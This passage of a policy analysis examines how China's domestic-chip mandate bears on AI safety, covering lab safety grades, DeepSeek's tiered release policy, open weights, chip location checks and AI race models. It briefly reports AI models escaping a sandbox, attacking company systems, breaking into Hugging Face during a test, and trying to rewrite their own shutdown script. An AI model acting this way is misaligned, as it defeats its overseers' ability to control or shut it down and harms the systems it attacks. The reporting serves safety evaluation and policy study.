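An international comparison also shows no simple link between compute and safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to three of nine companies, but not to Alibaba. The three are DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, which came last, and the American company xAI, which owns some of the largest AI data centres in the United States.

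The grades partly measure openness, so a lab that tests carefully but discloses nothing would score badly. Seven outside reviewers scored the companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public documents and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four companies did not answer the survey, including all three that failed.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published an AI risk management policy that names four risks it will assess: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns the new model to a tier, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

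| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Evidence of an ample safety margin, and approval by the committee |

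The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams, and can invite outside experts. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when they conflict with business interests.

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other labs have released. This is partly reasonable, because publishing a model weaker than one people can already download adds little danger. But each stronger open model from a rival raises the level at which DeepSeek's stricter checks begin. If weak chips keep a lab behind the frontier, most of its releases would also fall in L1, the tier with the lightest checks.

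MiniMax says limited computing power was its biggest constraint in building its M4 model, but the shortage did not stop it from running safety tests or acting on the results. In testing, MiniMax found that M4 could break some published encryption schemes, escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attack the company's own systems. It then strengthened those systems and kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version, offering them only to a few research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The article appeared in a state newspaper and relies on the company's own account.

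Some American labs have delayed training for safety reasons. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. A Chinese lab that is already months behind would find such a delay harder to accept. American commitments can also weaken. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

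### China's evaluation institutions

Chinese law already requires companies to test their models, though mostly for the content of their output. Before launching a model to the public, a company has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration and meet a standard that covers 31 risks, starting with political ones such as "undermining national unity". The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month, according to the China Media Project, a research group. The rules show that Beijing can impose heavy testing requirements on its labs when it wants to.

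Interest in other dangers is growing in China. In July 2026, a state-led project began building a benchmark to test large models for safety problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Warnings from Anthropic researchers about AI escaping human control drew attention in China in September, and Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (AsiaOne, 2026). That month the national cybersecurity standards committee issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), which warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might develop faster than people can foresee or control. The framework is non-binding guidance.

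China has a network of institutions rather than a single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Paul Triolo, who wrote part of the Asia Society report. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Tsinghua University works on international evaluation standards. A Beijing institute led by the researcher Zeng Yi studies catastrophic risks and has built a benchmark for them.

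Triolo thinks the Shanghai laboratory may be the country's most capable evaluator, but sees little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. The laboratory also develops models that compete with the ones it might test.

The mandate may affect state-funded safety evaluators more than it affects private labs, because its strictest reported rule covers data centres with state funding. These evaluators might have to test models on domestic chips, which would slow their work but probably not prevent it, since most tests only require running a finished model.

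### Publishing the weights

When a lab publishes a model's weights (its parameters), other companies can run the model on their own chips. The lab can then reach many users while owning few chips, and its foreign users can run the model on Nvidia hardware that the lab can't buy. A chip shortage therefore gives labs a reason to publish weights, and a mandate that leaves them with fewer chips strengthens that reason.

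This matters for safety because a lab cannot recall or patch weights that people have already downloaded (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The weights also come without the filters that block dangerous requests on the lab's own service. Concordia AI, a safety organization that works in China, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). DeepSeek now says it will run tests without those safeguards on every model it intends to publish, and will approve the hosted and downloadable versions separately.

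Removing a dangerous ability before publication gives limited protection, because users can retrain the model. Ansari cites an estimate that such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Users may therefore be able to restore some of what MiniMax removed from M4, depending on the removal method.

Lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that they made their release decisions for commercial reasons, that the government had not pressed them to keep weights private, and that Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed was a business matter. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argues that Chinese companies compete more for reach than for the most capable model. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he adds that even large American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to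 OpenAI or Anthropic.

A shortage of chips can also be part of the commercial case for publishing models, because a company that cannot serve all its customers gives up less income by letting others serve them. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has closed some models, while DeepSeek, which has fewer chips, intends to stay open. But Meta published its Llama models while it owned some of the world's largest Nvidia clusters, so labs with plenty of compute may publish too.

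Recent events also suggest that scarcity is not the main reason for Chinese labs' openness. The American rule of November 2026 made compute scarcer, and within weeks DeepSeek and MiniMax were placing more conditions on what they publish. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and contributed to the Asia Society report, traces the country's preference for openness to American technology sanctions that began in 2018, long before the current chip mandate. Scarcity probably strengthens a choice that many Chinese labs would have made anyway.

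Beijing could directly restrict the release of model weights. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Such controls would probably affect weight releases much more than the chip mandate does.

Open weights can also help with safety. Outside researchers can examine a published model closely, and defenders can use it without needing its developer's permission. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, during a safety test. A proprietary American model refused to help with the defence, according to Loke, and Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead.

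### Checks built into the chips

Some researchers want to use chips to enforce AI rules because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Only countries that met its safety rules could import advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled nuclear good.

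The proposal offers chips in return for inspections. The mandate weakens that offer, because a government that already keeps out foreign chips has less reason to accept inspections to get them. The offer still has some value because Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. People at the Shanghai conference also asked for access to TSMC's factories, which they saw as easier to get than the most advanced lithography machines. American bargaining power would then depend more on chipmaking and less on finished chips.

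#### Location checks

A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A server in southern Malaysia could use such a reply to confirm that a chip was not in mainland China.

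Ansari considers the software version of this check feasible in the near term. By one estimate, it would cost under a million dollars over several years and use a few dozen servers. Two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Bill Huizenga, introduced a bill in 2025 to collect location information from exported chips. Lohn told a congressional commission in April 2026 that the idea has drawbacks but some sacrifices are probably worthwhile.

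A location check can help Washington find smuggled chips, but it provides no information about the model running on a chip, including whether the lab has tested it properly.

#### Why Beijing objects

Controls built into American chips are one reason for the mandate, and worries about them prompted Beijing to summon Nvidia over its H20 chip in 2025. Lohn thinks Beijing may also fear depending on technology that a foreign government could cut off during a crisis. Each American proposal to build controls into chips makes that fear more reasonable and gives Beijing another reason to keep those chips out.

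Beijing's security worries are probably not the whole explanation. Early in 2026 it authorized some 400,000 H200s for its largest companies, which it might not have done if it thought Nvidia's chips were simply unsafe. The worries also help Huawei, so it is hard to tell how sincere they are.

Ansari thinks many governments would find remote shutdown unacceptable because a few chip-producing countries would control it. One proposed remedy is to require several governments to agree before anyone can use it, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

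#### What an agreement would need

Inspectors enforcing an international agreement would have to check how countries use their chips as well as where the chips are. They might want proof that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Engineers could build counters into chips to record the number of operations, but Ansari says these counters still need research. Ansari estimated in April 2026 that chipmakers might take 18 months to four years to develop them, and that customers might take another four years to install enough of the new chips. If work had started then, the counters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

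Huawei could put the same counters in its own chips, but the United States would have to trust that nobody had altered them at the factory. Ansari considers tampering during design or manufacture a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips. China would have the same doubt about Nvidia's chips. Both sides could examine a security processor with a public design, and inspectors could then cut open sample chips to check that they match the design.

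Other methods work no matter who makes the chips. Inspectors can visit data centres, compare electricity use with declared activity and look for undeclared sites with heat-sensing satellites. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now. Huawei clusters might be easier to find, because they need more chips and electricity than Nvidia clusters to train the same model.

The mandate therefore deprives Washington of a control it might have imposed alone. It does much less harm to an agreement both governments want. The loss is also mostly hypothetical so far, because the chips Beijing has turned away do not yet have to carry such checks.

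### A race between labs

Rivals may also skimp on safety because they fear losing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

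A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. With an enmity of 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as its own.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin over the team in second place:

*leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

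If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its safety level and winning.

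| Leader's margin | Leader's safety level (enmity 0.5) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 or more | 1.0 | 0% |

#### A wider gap now and a narrower one later

Suppose the United States would lead China by 0.2 without the mandate. The mandate widens the lead to 0.3 for some years by slowing Chinese labs, then narrows it to 0.1 because Chinese chips have improved. If the decisive AI arrives in the early period, the mandate cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. If it arrives in the later period, the mandate raises the chance from 60% to 80%. In this example, the mandate reduces the overall risk only if the decisive AI is more likely to arrive in the early period than in the later one.

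The effect may not be this even. Once the lead reaches the level of enmity, the leader is already as careful as it can be, so widening the lead brings no further benefit, but narrowing it could still do harm. If Huawei stays about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, as Somala and Bye expect, the later period may be far away or may never come.

The result also depends on whether the teams are companies or governments. If they are companies, only the gap between the top two matters, and both may well be American. In that case, slowing DeepSeek would not change how careful the leader is. The mandate affects the result only if governments are the real competitors or a Chinese lab is in second place.

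#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that there is a single winner and a single decision about safety, that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that teams cannot make agreements. It also treats skimping on safety as a way to go faster, although some safety work makes a product better and easier to sell.

Its most doubtful assumption, when applied to Chinese labs, is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A lab in fifth place can do serious harm by publishing a dangerous model. A larger American lead might make the leading lab more cautious, but that would not prevent this harm.

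There is some experimental evidence that players who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

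The two researchers had predicted that higher risks would make players more careful and that players' general attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was ahead cut those odds by about a quarter.

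The result for the lead is fragile, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. The players were also individuals with small stakes, not companies with regulators and shareholders. If the pattern does hold for labs, a mandate that sets Chinese labs back would make them less careful, while American labs could be more careful.

Newer models cover in more detail whether rivals can agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, a slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

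A Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia deals with foreign companies that can see roughly how much computing it uses. A lab that trains at home on Huawei chips does not, so the mandate could leave outsiders knowing less about what Chinese labs can do. That would make it much harder for rival firms to hold back, because when firms make repeated choices, each can hold back for as long as it sees the others doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because in their model very hostile teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another. The difference probably arises because their teams choose only once.
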